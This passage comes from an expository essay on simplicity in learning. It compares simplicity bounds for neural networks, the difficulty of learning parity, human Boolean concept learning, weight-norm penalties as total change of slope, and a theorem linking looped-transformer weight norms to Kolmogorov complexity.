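The derivation also supports Carlsmith's suspicion that the bound is not very informative about any particular network, since it works for every sampling procedure that has a short description. For seven inputs the bound rules nothing out, because its right-hand side is greater than 1. Any table of 128 entries has a program of little more than 128 bits, whereas describing a ten-layer network in an ordinary programming language takes thousands. The informative result is the measured bound P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) − b), where K̃(f) is the complexity of f as measured by a compression program, and the researchers fit or estimate the constants a and b.

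Simple outputs with low probability are common. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (Alaskandarani and Dingle, 2022) examines four processes that turn inputs into patterns, including a very simple computer, the folding of RNA molecules, and polynomials with random coefficients. In plots of probability against complexity, the points filled a triangle below the bound, with some simple patterns close to the bound and others far below it. According to the paper, the same triangle appears in nearly every such system studied so far, including networks. One reason is that these processes are less powerful than a universal computer. They may have no efficient way to produce a pattern that a short program could print, and they can't produce some patterns at all.

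They also tested how well complexity predicts which of two patterns is more probable, a task where random guessing is right 50% of the time. When random inputs generated the two patterns, guessing the simpler one was right 78–82% of the time. When the researchers instead gave every output an equal chance of being picked, accuracy fell to 63% for the simple computer, the only one of the four they had sampled thoroughly. Accuracy differs because most random inputs lead to patterns near the bound.

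Mingard and colleagues also introduce their result as an upper bound, but in their discussion they write that P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K(f)). This reasonably describes the functions that random weights usually produce. But designers choose the function they intend rather than drawing it at random, and they may well want a simple function whose probability is far below the bound.

### Parity

The standard example of such a function is *parity*, which outputs 1 if the number of ones in the input is odd. A person can state it in one sentence, and in Python it is `sum(x) % 2`. Its table is also regular. Starting with 0, one repeatedly appends a copy of the string with zeros and ones swapped, which gives 01, 0110, 01101001, and so on. Seven repetitions give all 128 entries.

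The smallest networks compute parity with probability exactly zero, whatever the distribution of their weights. Take a single unit that outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0 and 0 otherwise. To compute parity on two inputs, it must output 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both positive, and so is their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. It must also output 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so neither b nor w₁ + w₂ + b is positive, and their sum, also w₁ + w₂ + 2b, is not positive. No weights satisfy both requirements. The unit can compute 14 of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, all except parity and its opposite.

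Larger networks can compute parity. For seven-bit inputs, seven hidden units can detect whether the input has at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to seven, and the output unit can alternately add and subtract their outputs. But random draws are unlikely to produce the coordinated weights this requires. Parity gives different outputs for all 448 pairs of inputs that differ in a single bit, while a table filled in by coin tosses does so for about half of them. A network in the ordered regime tends to give similar inputs the same output, so parity should be among the functions it is least likely to compute.

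Parity is hard to learn through training for a related reason. Any rule that ignores one of the relevant bits is right exactly half the time, because flipping that bit always changes the correct answer. A network that has picked out six of the seven bits scores no better than one that has picked out none, so it gets no signal that it is close. Theorists have proved that for a broad class of learners, those that rely on statistical averages over the data, the number of queries needed to find an unknown parity rule grows exponentially in the worst case.

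Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, tested how well current architectures learn the parity of half of d input bits when they aren't told which half. Specifying the half adds little to the length of a program for the rule, about 8 bits for d = 10 and 19 bits for d = 22, while the full table for d = 22 has more than four million entries. Paren compared a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a plain network in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, with a small *transformer*, the architecture behind language models, which reads the bits as a sequence.

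Given 10,000 training steps, the MLP reliably learned the rule up to d = 16 from 8,000 examples and up to d = 22 from 80,000. The transformer also learned it at d = 16 from 8,000 examples, but it did worse with more data. With 80,000 examples and d = 18, it got only 50.6% of its training examples right. When every batch contained new examples, it failed for all d above 10.

More examples can't make it harder to work out which rule is correct, so Paren attributes the failure to slow optimisation. When the number of steps grew in proportion to the data, the transformer learned the 18-bit rule perfectly from 80,000 examples. For d = 22, it reached only 70% accuracy on new inputs after 300,000 steps on 240,000 examples. So parity can be hard for a network because gradient descent takes very long to find it, a difficulty that neither program length nor the network prior captures.

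However, both networks learned the 16-bit rule perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs. Countless other functions fit those examples, including a memorised list with arbitrary answers for all other inputs. So with enough time and data, both architectures learned the short rule instead of just memorising the examples. The transformer did so even when some labels were wrong, whereas the MLP often memorised the wrong labels.

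A second experiment is closer to the problem of intended solutions. Paren gave the networks five "weak" parity rules on a few bits each, which matched the correct answer 60% of the time, and one "strong" rule that was always right but could use more bits. With 8,000 examples, both networks struggled to use the strong rule once it had ten or more bits, although they fitted almost all of the training data. When the weak rules had only two bits each, the networks struggled only once the strong rule had 14 or more. A person could state the strong rule, which was the intended one, in one sentence, but the networks could do well in training without it.

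These results don't isolate the effect of any penalty. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP, and only the transformer used weight decay and dropout (switching off random units during training). Paren expects most definitions of simplicity in the literature to be highly correlated except on carefully constructed functions. Parity is such a function, so it shows that a function with a short program can be hard to learn, but not that this is common.

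### How people learn Boolean rules

People also find parity difficult if they have to learn it from examples. In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied rules that sort eight objects with three yes/no features into two groups of four. There are only six such rules if we count rules as the same when they differ only by swapping features or their values. The easiest depends on a single feature, and the hardest is parity.

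Feldman (2000) noticed in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* that the length of a formula explains this order. He wrote each rule with "and", "or" and "not", made the formula as short as he could, and counted how many times features appear in it. "a and b, or a and not b" reduces to "a" and has length 1. "a and b, or not a and not b" can't be shortened and has length 4. The six rules have lengths 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, and people had found them difficult in this order, with the three rules of length 6 about equally hard.

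Feldman then tested 41 kinds of rule with three or four features on a total of 215 people. The objects were drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. Participants saw all the examples and non-examples of a "species" together for a limited time (10 seconds when two amoebas formed the smaller group) and then classified every amoeba from memory. They made more mistakes when the rule's shortest formula was longer. They also did better when the smaller group was labelled as the examples.

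Feldman calls this a law, with difficulty directly proportional to formula length. That seems too strong, because formula length and labelling together explained only about half of the variation in performance. Within single families of rules, length explained from 37% to 98% of the variation. Feldman acknowledged that other processing factors and strategies must be involved. *The logic of human learning*, a commentary by Chater (2000) published with the paper, called the result important within its restricted domain and asked how far it would extend to other kinds of learning. Fass and Feldman (2002) partly answered this in *Categorization Under Complexity*, finding that a minimum description length model accounted well for how people learn both regular and highly irregular two-dimensional categories.

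Formula length depends on the permitted connectives and is not Kolmogorov complexity, although Feldman describes it as an essentially universal measure. Adding the connective "exactly one of the two" shortens the formula for parity on three features from length 10 to length 3. Without it, the obvious way of building a parity formula quadruples the length whenever the number of inputs doubles, from 4 for two inputs to 16 for four and 64 for eight, while the Python program stays the same. People's mistakes match formula length better when this connective is excluded.

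Parity also shows that human description length depends on how it is measured. The rule takes only a few words to state ("an odd number of them"), but people learning from examples made more mistakes on it than on any of the other five. Designers usually think of length in words when they specify what they want, but a network that learns from examples is in a position more like that of Feldman's participants.

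Those participants also had an advantage over most networks, because the drawings showed the relevant features plainly and the formula doesn't count the work of recognising them. A network that starts from pixels would have to compute the number of nuclei before it could use a rule about that number. Similarly, the answer for the tree photographs in the previous section took one bit, but computing it took a long program.

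### People and networks on the same task

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From simple to complex*, had people and networks learn the same task, telling "good" bees from "bad" ones by wing length, body pattern and number of legs. The 87 participants saw all eight possible bees in each of 48 rounds and got feedback on every answer. A rule based on one feature was right more often than chance but not always. The networks had one hidden layer of 20 units and received the features as three numbers.

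The researchers measured a rule's complexity by its *sensitivity*, the number of features that would each change the answer if changed alone. They averaged this number over all inputs. A constant function has sensitivity 0, a rule based on one feature has sensitivity 1, and parity on three features has sensitivity 3, the maximum. Since they couldn't observe a person's rule directly, they fitted a statistical model to infer from the person's answers which rule they were using at each moment.

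Sensitivity rose during training in both people and networks. Both also learned the bees that fit the one-feature rules sooner than the exceptions. The first result is less informative, because a network that begins with nearly constant answers and ends with a sensitive function has to become more sensitive at some point. In a final test with one feature hidden, people tended to rely on the same features as during learning, but this analysis covered only 20 participants.

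This is direct evidence that the two orderings can agree, at least for rules on three features that both learners receive ready-made. In both orderings, rules whose answer rarely changes when one feature changes come first. Program length would give a different order, because parity has a shorter program than many functions that are much less sensitive.

A different kind of simplicity matters when people choose between explanations. In *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, a preregistered study in the journal eLife, participants saw ten dots and two shapes, such as a point and a line. They had to decide which shape the dots came from, as if the shapes were flower beds and the dots were seeds from a flower in one of them. A line is more flexible than a point because the flower could have grown anywhere along it, so an ideal reasoner chooses the point when the dots are equally far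 from both. Each of four pairs of shapes tested a different aspect of flexibility: the number of dimensions, the length of the line, its curvature, and whether the best fit lies at the end of the line.

The 202 participants were sensitive to all four aspects. On a scale where 0 means ignoring an aspect and 1 means weighing it ideally, they averaged about 4.7 for the number of dimensions, 2.2 for curvature, 1.1 for ends and 0.2 for length. The researchers then asked another 201 people which shape was closer to the centre of the dots. Flexibility is irrelevant to that question, but these participants still favoured the simpler shape, with sensitivities of 2.3, 2.3, 0.9 and 0.2 in the same order.

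Unlike people, artificial networks took flexibility into account only when the training task rewarded it. Fifty networks trained to identify the true source of the dots learned to do this, and came closer to the ideal than people did. Fifty others, trained to pick the closer shape, ignored flexibility almost completely.

This doesn't contradict Mingard and colleagues, who measured the complexity of the function a network computes. The dots experiment measured whether that function penalises flexible explanations, roughly as COMP(𝓗) does in refined MDL. A network can have a strong built-in preference for simple functions and still learn one that ignores the flexibility of explanations, if the training data reward that.

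One eLife reviewer asked whether four pairs of shapes are enough, and whether sensitivity to these quantities is really a preference for simpler shapes. The researchers replied that people chose the simpler shape even when both fitted equally well, and that two of the four quantities varied continuously from trial to trial. Another reviewer pointed out that some of these quantities are hard to calculate, so people are unlikely to be computing them as they choose. The researchers had already suggested that people may give more weight to what is easy to compute. The number of dimensions is easy to see and had the largest effect in the first experiment, while length, which in general requires adding up over all the possibilities, had the smallest.

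### Simple or merely easy

The psychologist Ansgar Endress argues more broadly, in *In defense of epicycles* (2023), that formal simplicity is generally unrelated to what people find easy, and that people prefer simple explanations only when these are also easier to process.

Some of his evidence compares different operations. People notice more readily that a figure is symmetrical than that it consists of two identical shapes side by side, although a mirror image takes an extra step to produce. Cases where the operation stays the same and only the material changes are more telling, because any measure based only on a rule's form has to treat them alike. Seven-month-old babies recognise the pattern in "dubaba", where the second syllable is repeated, and apply it to new syllables. Adults learn such patterns from vowels but not from consonants. They also fail to learn them from word classes,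 such as noun–noun–verb, even though they can recognise the classes and learn other regularities about them.

Endress also reinterprets experiments in which people seem to favour simplicity. Asked to explain two symptoms in a space alien, participants in a 2007 study by Tania Lombrozo overwhelmingly preferred one disease that causes both to two separate diseases. They may have preferred fewer causes, but a single cause also makes the symptoms easier to remember as a unit. In a later study, people preferred an explanation with three causes to one with two when it left fewer causes unexplained. For example, they preferred to attribute weight loss and fatigue to poor appetite and insomnia, both caused by depression, rather than to poor appetite and insomnia alone. The extra cause connects the other two, which may again make the explanation easier to remember.

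The reinterpretations are plausible but hard to tell apart from the original explanation, because the simpler account was also the easier one in these experiments. The comparisons across materials are stronger evidence. They count against any single measure of length meant for every kind of material, but less against Feldman's result, which compares rules within one kind. His program assigned the amoebas' features to the rules at random, so differences between features couldn't explain why longer formulas were harder.

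Endress objects that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the description language, which for a person is the set of operations built into the mind. To know which of two tasks is simpler for a person, we would need a complete list of those operations, and nobody has one.

He notes that one could instead infer the list from what people find easy. Rules that people learn easily would then be short only because someone chose the language to make them short. To avoid the empty sense of "simple" from the first section, the list would have to predict what people find easy in tasks that weren't used to choose it.

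## Curve fitting: what a weight-norm penalty charges for

As noted earlier, multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network without biases by the same positive number changes their norm but not the network's yes/no answers. If the network outputs a number instead, most rescalings of the weights change the function it computes. One kind of rescaling doesn't, and it shows what an L2 penalty on the weights means for that function.

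### From squared weights to units

Take a network with one input x, one output and one hidden layer of ReLU units. A unit with incoming weight w, bias b and outgoing weight v adds

v · [wx + b]₊

to the output, where [z]₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Now multiply w and b by a positive number a, and divide v by a. The contents of the bracket become a times larger, the outgoing weight makes the result a times smaller, and the output stays the same. The two squared weights, however, now add up to

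a²w² + v²/a² = (a|w| − |v|/a)² + 2|wv|.

The squared bracket is never negative, and it is zero when the two weights have the same size, so the smallest possible sum is 2|wv|. For example, if a unit has w = 8 and v = ½, the squares add up to 64.25. Setting a = ¼ turns both weights into 2, and the sum falls to 8.

Here, a unit's strength means |wv|. If training finds the best weights, every unit is balanced in this way, and the L2 penalty on the weights equals twice the sum of the strengths, which makes it an L1 penalty on units. As s approaches 0, the slope of s² also approaches 0, while the slope of s stays constant. An L1 penalty therefore removes a weak unit entirely unless the unit reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. However wide the network is, some optimal solution for N data points uses at most N + 1 units. But the penalty doesn't count units, since two copies of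 strength ½ add as much to it as one of strength 1.

This is nearly the opposite of the two-weight network at the start, where an L2 penalty favoured using both weights. Within each unit, the penalty still favours spreading weight across inputs. With several inputs, a unit's strength is |v| times the length of its incoming weight vector, so the penalty favours few units but not few inputs per unit.

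### The total change of slope

One can now ask for the cheapest way to compute a given function f. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, define its cost R(f) as half the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network can compute f or come arbitrarily close to it. They prove that

R(f) = max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

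The integral is the total change in slope along the whole line, counting upward and downward bends alike. The other term adds the slopes at the two ends.

The cost can't be lower than either term. Each unit can be rescaled so that its incoming weight is 1 or −1, which makes its strength |v|. The unit is flat on one side of a threshold and sloped on the other, so it bends the curve at one point, by v. A total bend of 10 therefore takes a total strength of at least 10. At the far right, only the units with incoming weight 1 are active, so the slope there is the sum of their v. At the far left, only the units with incoming weight −1 are active, so the slope is minus the sum of their v. The sum of the two slopes counts each unit once, as v or −v, so its size can't exceed the total strength. The harder half of the proof shows that a total strength equal to the larger term is always enough.

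The V-shape y = |x| is the sum of two units, [x]₊ and [−x]₊, whose weights are all 1 or −1. The squared weights add up to 4, and the penalty is half that, 2, which equals the change in slope from −1 to 1. The slope of sin x goes from 1 to −1 and back in each period, so each period adds 4 to the penalty. For A sin ωx, the slope swings between Aω and −Aω, so each period adds 4Aω.

Because of the second term, even a straight line is penalized. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) avoids this by adding an unpenalized direct connection from input to output. The penalty then equals the total change of slope.

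| Function | Cost | Cost if straight lines are free |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp: flat up to 0, then y = x | 1 | 1 |
| y = x | 2 | 0 |
| V-shape: y = abs(x) | 2 | 2 |
| y = 100x | 200 | 0 |
| sin x for 10 periods, straight beyond | 40 | 40 |
| sin x for 100 periods, straight beyond | 400 | 400 |
| sin x for all x | infinite | infinite |

Neither column tracks description length. "A sine wave" is as short a phrase as "a V-shape", and going from 10 periods to 100 adds only one digit to the description and about 3.3 bits to a program that stores the number, but it adds 360 to the penalty in a network with one hidden layer. A sine that goes on forever is the easiest of the three sines to describe, yet its penalty is infinite. In the first column, y = 100x has the same penalty as fifty periods of a sine, although a person might get from y = x to y = 100x by switching from metres to centimetres.

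These figures depend on the theorem's conditions: one input, a single hidden layer, ReLU units and no penalty on the biases. Savarese and colleagues warn that penalizing the biases would change the result substantially. The width need not be infinite, because a network with as many hidden units as data points can fit the data. The theorem describes the best possible weights, which training may not reach. In the paper's one demonstration, networks with 20 and 100 hidden units fitted ten points with a very small penalty coefficient, and both reached the minimum penalty of 4.35. They computed visibly different curves, which is possible because a gradual bend and a sharp corner incur the same penalty if the total bending is the same.

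### Through the samples of a sine

Suppose the data are samples of sin x over ten periods, taken at the zeros, peaks and troughs. Savarese and colleagues prove that joining neighbouring points with straight lines always gives a curve with the smallest possible penalty. Here that curve is a zigzag with slopes of ±2/π, or about ±0.64. Its slope changes by about 1.27 at each of the 20 peaks and troughs, so its penalty is about 25.5, compared with 40 for the sine.

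Denser sampling reduces the difference in penalty but doesn't eliminate it. With twelve samples per period, the penalty per period is 3.82 for the straight lines and 4 for the sine. The sine reaches its maximum slope of 1 only at single points, so a straight line between two samples is always a little less steep than that. The sine that generated the data therefore never has the lowest penalty of all the curves through the samples, but with enough samples the lowest-penalty curve is so close to the sine that the difference hardly matters.

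Outside the sampled range, the lowest-penalty curve differs greatly from the sine. It keeps the slope of its last segment forever, because another turn would increase the penalty and no data point requires one. One period after the last sample, it has climbed to 4, while the sine is back at 0.

A short program for the same data would produce a wave that continues beyond the data. With four points per period, a sine wave and a triangular wave both fit, and which has the shorter program depends on the programming language. It is probably the sine wave in a language with a built-in sine function and the triangular wave in one with only arithmetic. With twelve points per period, the triangular wave no longer fits.

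People also continue the wave, even as young children. In *Intuitions of mathematical curves in young children's drawings*, Ciccione, Lubineau and colleagues (2025) asked about 80 children aged five and six to trace a curve on the left half of a sheet and continue it. When the curve went up and down, so did 91% of the five-year-olds' continuations and 99.5% of the six-year-olds'. The children also drew shorter periods when the given curve had shorter ones. They saw whole curves, not separate points, so the experiment doesn't show how they would fill the gaps between samples. When six-year-olds continued a sine wave with the wrong shape, they drew a zigzag 22 times out of 23. A zigzag is also the shape that gives the network the smallest weight penalty between the points.

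In a multiple-choice version, other children saw a wave whose swings got smaller, and most often chose a continuation in which the swings stayed the same size. (Children who drew their own continuations tended to make the swings smaller.) A weight-norm penalty is instead lower for the shrinking swings, because their slopes are gentler. The children who chose same-size swings apparently found it simpler for nothing to change from one swing to the next, but the penalty on a network with one hidden layer doesn't depend on whether a bend repeats an earlier one.

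Adults don't all extend a pattern in the same way either. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* describes a task in which people learned to predict an output that fell as the input rose from 80 to 100 and then rose again from 100 to 120. When asked about inputs from 50 to 75 and from 125 to 150, some people extended the two arms of the V, while others continued up and down in a wave. *Function estimation* reviews experiments with a parabola, in which some people followed the curve outwards and others stayed near the value of the closest example they had seen. The network with the smallest weight penalty instead continues beyond the data in a straight line with the slope of the last segment, because a parabola over the whole line has an infinite penalty.

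The weight penalty, description length and human judgment sometimes agree. If the samples come from |x| and include the tip, the V-shape with straight arms is the only curve with the minimum penalty, `abs(x)` is a very short program, and many people would extend the samples the same way. For points on a sloping straight line, the three agree if the network has the direct connection, because the line then has no penalty. Without that connection, a ramp that follows the points but goes flat just before the first one has half the penalty of the full line, although hardly anyone would call it simpler. People find linear relations easier to learn than non-linear ones, and the children continued straight lines with a curve only 7% of the time. So the three agree on curves with few bends, but they disagree when a curve has many bends that follow a short rule, at least in a network with one hidden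 layer.

### More inputs

With two inputs the function is a surface, and each ReLU unit folds it along a straight line across the whole plane. Ongie, Willett and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, extended the theorem to any number of inputs, d. The penalty is roughly the total strength of all the folds. More precisely, it depends on the L1 norm of the Radon transform of the (d + 1)/2 power of the function's Laplacian. The Laplacian is the sum of the second derivatives, and the Radon transform, which is also used in CT scans, adds up a quantity along every line or plane.

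The penalty is now infinite for some very plain shapes, such as a square pyramid on flat ground. A child can describe this pyramid, and its formula is just max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|). But its edges stop at the top and at the ground, whereas folds go on forever, so no finite number of units in one hidden layer can compute it.

A second hidden layer solves this. Four units in the first layer compute the absolute values, and one unit in the second layer subtracts them from 1 and replaces negative results with zero. The squares of all the weights add up to 9. Ongie and Parhi divide the sum of squares by the number of weight layers L, which for L = 2 gives the same penalty as before. The pyramid's penalty is therefore at most 3 with three weight layers, but infinite with two.

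Adding a layer is a bit like changing the programming language, but no invariance theorem limits the effect. Ongie and Parhi prove that, for a function with a single output, the penalty with three layers is at most (4R + 2)/3, where R is the penalty with two. The pyramid shows that no such bound exists in the other direction. Ongie and Parhi also list as an open problem whether every further layer gives more functions a finite penalty.

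### More layers

If a signal passes through L weights in a row, the balancing argument gives a minimum penalty, measured as the average squared weight, of p^(2/L), where p, the path's strength, is the absolute product of the weights. With L = 2, one path of strength 1 has the same penalty as two of strength ½. With L = 4, the single path's penalty is still 1, but the two weaker paths have a combined penalty of about 1.41. As L grows, the penalty for any path of nonzero strength approaches 1, so the total approaches the number of such paths. For networks made of separate sub-networks side by side, without biases, Savarese and colleagues prove that every optimal solution for N data points uses at most N sub-networks when L is at least 3. When L = 2, at least one optimal solution does, but others may use more.

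Ongie and Parhi find the same exponent in ordinary, fully connected ReLU networks. Making a function ten times taller multiplies its penalty by ten when L = 2, but only by about 1.6 when L = 10. As networks without ReLUs get deeper, the penalty tends towards the *rank*, the smallest number of hidden units through which all the information can pass. The earlier linear network, whose 50 outputs all equal the same sum, has rank 1, so depth makes the penalty favour a shared summary more strongly. The one-layer theory has several competing extensions to networks with ReLUs, and *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) relates one of them to the sum of squared weights.

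Depth can also keep the penalty for repetition low. Two units can compute a "tent", 2[x]₊ − 4[x − ½]₊, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the tent's output into a second tent gives two teeth, a third gives four, and a chain of seven gives 64. The squared weights of this chain add up to 262, and each further tent doubles the number of teeth and adds 40 to the sum. With one hidden layer, the same 64 teeth require a sum of about 65,000, and doubling the number of teeth roughly quadruples it. One more layer at the end of the deep network could round the teeth into something close to a sine, adding a fixed amount to the sum. In a deep network, the penalty for a wave can therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of periods, much as the length of a program does. The work on looped transformers explores this resemblance.

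The chain of seven tents shows that weights with a low penalty exist, but not that training would find them. When Savarese and colleagues fitted their ten points using two, three and four hidden layers, the curves were still ones that minimize the penalty for a single hidden layer. That was one informal trial, and ten points contain little repetition that extra layers could use. Any finite ReLU network's curve is straight after its last bend, so it can't continue a row of teeth forever. But if the data covered only the first 40 of the 64 teeth, the chain would still produce the other 24 with no increase in the penalty.

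## Looped transformers: minimum weight norm and shortest program

The chain of seven tents contains the same tent seven times, and each further copy adds 40 to the sum of squared weights. A *looped* network needs only one copy, because it repeatedly applies a single block of layers to its own output until one output unit signals a stop. A weight penalty applies to the stored weights, so extra passes don't increase it. Doubling the number of teeth takes one more pass, and only the weights that store the number of passes may need to change.

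Computer programs have the same property, because a loop takes the same number of bits whether it runs ten times or a million. Musat (2026) proves a formal version of this resemblance in *Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*. The paper is a preprint, but it makes the strongest formal case so far that small weights correspond to short programs.

### What the theorem states

The networks in the theorem are looped transformers. A transformer reads a row of positions called its *context*, and here the context grows by one position with every pass, so the network never runs out of memory. Each weight has to come from a fixed, finite list of values, such as −1, 0 and 1, a condition known as *constant precision*. Let δ be the size of the smallest non-zero value on the list. Let W(f) be the smallest penalty with which any such network, however large, can compute f. The penalty can be the sum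 of the weights' absolute values (p = 1), the sum of their squares (p = 2) or the sum of any higher power p. The theorem says that

W(f) / δ^p ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f) as K(f) → ∞,

where "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1.

If every non-zero weight has size δ, each one adds δ^p to the penalty. The left side is therefore the number of non-zero weights. For a program of a million bits, log₂ K is about 20, and the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights. Each weight then accounts for 20 bits of the program, which seems too many for a number that can only be −1, 0 or 1.

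The positions of the non-zero weights carry the extra information. Describing a shuffle of the 1,000 labels of the temperature scale, as in an earlier example, takes about 8,500 bits. A network can store the shuffle in a grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, with one non-zero weight in each row to mark where that label goes. That is about 8.5 bits per non-zero weight, even though those weights are all equal.

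### Why the weights need a smallest size

The theorem would fail if nonzero weights had no smallest size. A single weight between 0 and 1 could then have a million binary digits that encode a program, and its square would still be less than 1, so the penalty would not measure the program's length. Weights with infinitely many digits could also encode functions that no program computes.

If every non-zero weight has size at least δ and at most M, each one adds between δ^p and M^p to the penalty. The penalty therefore equals the number of non-zero weights up to a constant factor, for any power p.

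Such a factor can still change which of two small networks ranks as simpler. In the two-weight network at the start, (1, 1) has a smaller sum of squares than (2, 0) but more non-zero weights. This stops mattering in the limit, because specifying a weight's location takes more information as the network grows, but specifying its value doesn't, and a weight of size δ marks a location just as well as a larger weight does.

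### From a network to a program

One half of the proof shows that a network with a small penalty has a short description. Let n be the penalty divided by δ^p. The network has at most n non-zero weights. After removing every unit whose incoming weights are all zero, at most about n units remain, so it takes about log₂ n bits to identify the unit a connection comes from. The description lists the weights row by row, so it doesn't have to repeat the row for each one.

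The list also has to give each weight's value. A weight of size mδ can have a codeword of about m bits, and since it adds m^p to n, the codewords for all the values take only some multiple of n bits. A program can consist of this list and a fixed routine that runs any looped transformer from its list of weights. Therefore

K(f) ≤ n log₂ n + O(n),

and n can't be much smaller than K(f) / log₂ K(f).

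### From a program to a network

For the other half, Musat stores a program in a square grid of weights that are either 0 or δ. A b × b grid has b² weights, so there are "b² choose k" ways to set exactly k of them to δ. If that number is at least 2^m, the grid can hold any m-bit program.

The network reads the grid one entry per pass. Two counters, each made of b units with exactly one on, track the current column and row. Multiplying the grid by the column counter picks out the current column. The network then adds δ to the entry in the current row, subtracts δ from every entry in the column, and replaces negative results with zero. This leaves the entry in the current row unchanged and sets the others to zero. The counters and the reading circuit need about 11b more weights.

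The network writes the entries into its context as it reads them. Another circuit then decodes the program and runs it, using the context as memory. One unit marks the current position in memory, attention fetches the symbols on either side, and later layers compute the next step. This circuit is the same for every program, so its share of the penalty approaches zero as programs get longer.

Unlike the networks in the previous sections, the looped network in this construction can compute parity for inputs of any length with a fixed set of weights, because a program for parity is short however many inputs there are.

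### How long a program has to be

The figure of 50,000 weights is a limiting estimate, which real sizes approach slowly as programs get longer. For a million-bit program, the proof uses a grid with 2,518 rows. The network needs about 173,000 non-zero weights, of which about 145,000 are in the grid and hold the program, and about 28,000 read the grid. (The proof uses a looser bound of about 375,000 for the grid, which simplifies the calculation.) A grid with 4,500 rows would reduce the total only slightly, to about 160,000. These totals leave out the circuit that runs the program. With the proof's choice of grid size, each non-zero weight in the grid holds about 7 bits of a million-bit program instead of 20, and about 25 bits of a trillion-bit program instead of 40.

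Finer precision makes the approach to the limit even slower. Most of the weights in the counters have size 1, whatever the value of δ. If δ is 0.01 and the penalty is the sum of squares, the stored program adds only about 15 to the penalty, while the circuit that reads it adds about 22,700. The circuit would account for almost all of the penalty, though a different design might reduce its share. Neural networks do run at finite precision, as the theorem assumes, but they may still be far from the limit. Experiments with formal languages have shown that L1 and L2 penalties can fail to favour the shortest solution in small networks.

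A ratio that approaches 1 also gives only a weak guarantee about which of two rules has the smaller penalty. Suppose the intended rule takes 1,000,000 bits and a rival takes 1,000,040. By the formula, the rival needs about two more weights. If the true minimum for either rule deviates from the formula by as little as 0.1%, that is 50 weights, and the longer rule could easily have the smaller penalty. The invariance theorem limits the disagreement between two programming languages to a constant number of bits, but the disagreement here can grow with the length of the programs. The looped-transformer theorem does guarantee that a rule half as long as its rival has the smaller penalty, provided both are long enough.

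### Finding the smallest weights

The theorem concerns the best possible weights, and Musat says it doesn't cover how training proceeds. No training method can reach the best weights in every case. If one did, we could use the smallest penalty for a string to compute a lower bound on its Kolmogorov complexity that grows without limit as the penalty grows. Computing such a bound leads to the same contradiction as computing the complexity itself.

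There is some evidence that this is a practical problem too. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed training objectives for transformers from the two-part code. They used a code for the weights based on an adjustable mixture of bell curves, instead of a plain weight norm. The minimum of such an objective provably comes within a constant of the shortest two-part code as the transformer's time and memory grow. For one algorithmic task, they built a solution by hand that generalised well and scored better on their objective than less compressible solutions. But standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find such a solution.

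The penalty must also have the right strength. Minimising L(D | f) + λ · W(f) should give the same result as minimising the two-part code L(D | f) + K(f), but W(f) is smaller than K(f) by a factor of about log₂ K(f) / δ^p, so λ has to be about δ^(−p) times the logarithm of the length of the shortest total description of the data. Nobody knows that length in advance, but a rough guess is enough. For a million-bit description, a guess that is twice too high changes λ by only 5%. With λ set this way, the total description length approaches the shortest possible, again in the sense that their ratio approaches 1. Musat notes that the resulting function need not be the one with the shortest description. If all the candidates fit the data equally well, λ doesn't affect which one is selected, and the selection depends on small differences between their penalties.

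### Random weights

Mingard and colleagues found that random weights favour simple functions in ordinary networks. Musat's partial results suggest that random looped transformers do not favour short programs in the same way. Suppose we draw the weights independently in larger and larger networks. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm falls to zero. If that number stays finite, almost every network produces no output.

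The second result holds because a network can only produce output if some unit has both a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero weight leading to the output. If a network has a billion weights, with an average of only 1,000 non-zero ones scattered among them, the chance that it has such a unit is at most 0.2%. The case with unlimited non-zero weights is less settled, since these networks may still favour short programs in a way their norms don't show.

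The norm by itself is not a description length either. A weight of a given size adds the same amount to the norm wherever it is, but specifying its position takes more bits when there are more possible positions. As a result, too many functions have small norms. If we gave each function f a probability of 2^(−W(f)), the probabilities would add up to infinity, and the same would happen with any other base. Kraft's inequality therefore rules out a code with these lengths.

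### How far to trust the proof

Musat reports using language models extensively to find earlier work and construct the proofs. The models also helped write the appendices, which contain the explicit circuits, but the main text is entirely human-written. Musat says every idea proposed by AI was checked carefully.

The construction in an earlier version of the paper stored only one bit of the program per weight. That version described both of its bounds as tight, but the grid construction improves on it by a factor of log₂ K. It also claimed that weight decay gives looped networks a prior close to Solomonoff's, a claim the later version replaces with the negative results on random weights. The main steps of the new proof are simple enough to follow by hand, which makes it more credible, but an independent check of the details would still be useful.

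### Circuit size in networks without loops

Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, proves a related result for *ResNets*, which have no loops. Each layer of a ResNet adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. For these networks, the norm tracks *circuit size*, the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to compute a function from the binary digits of its inputs.

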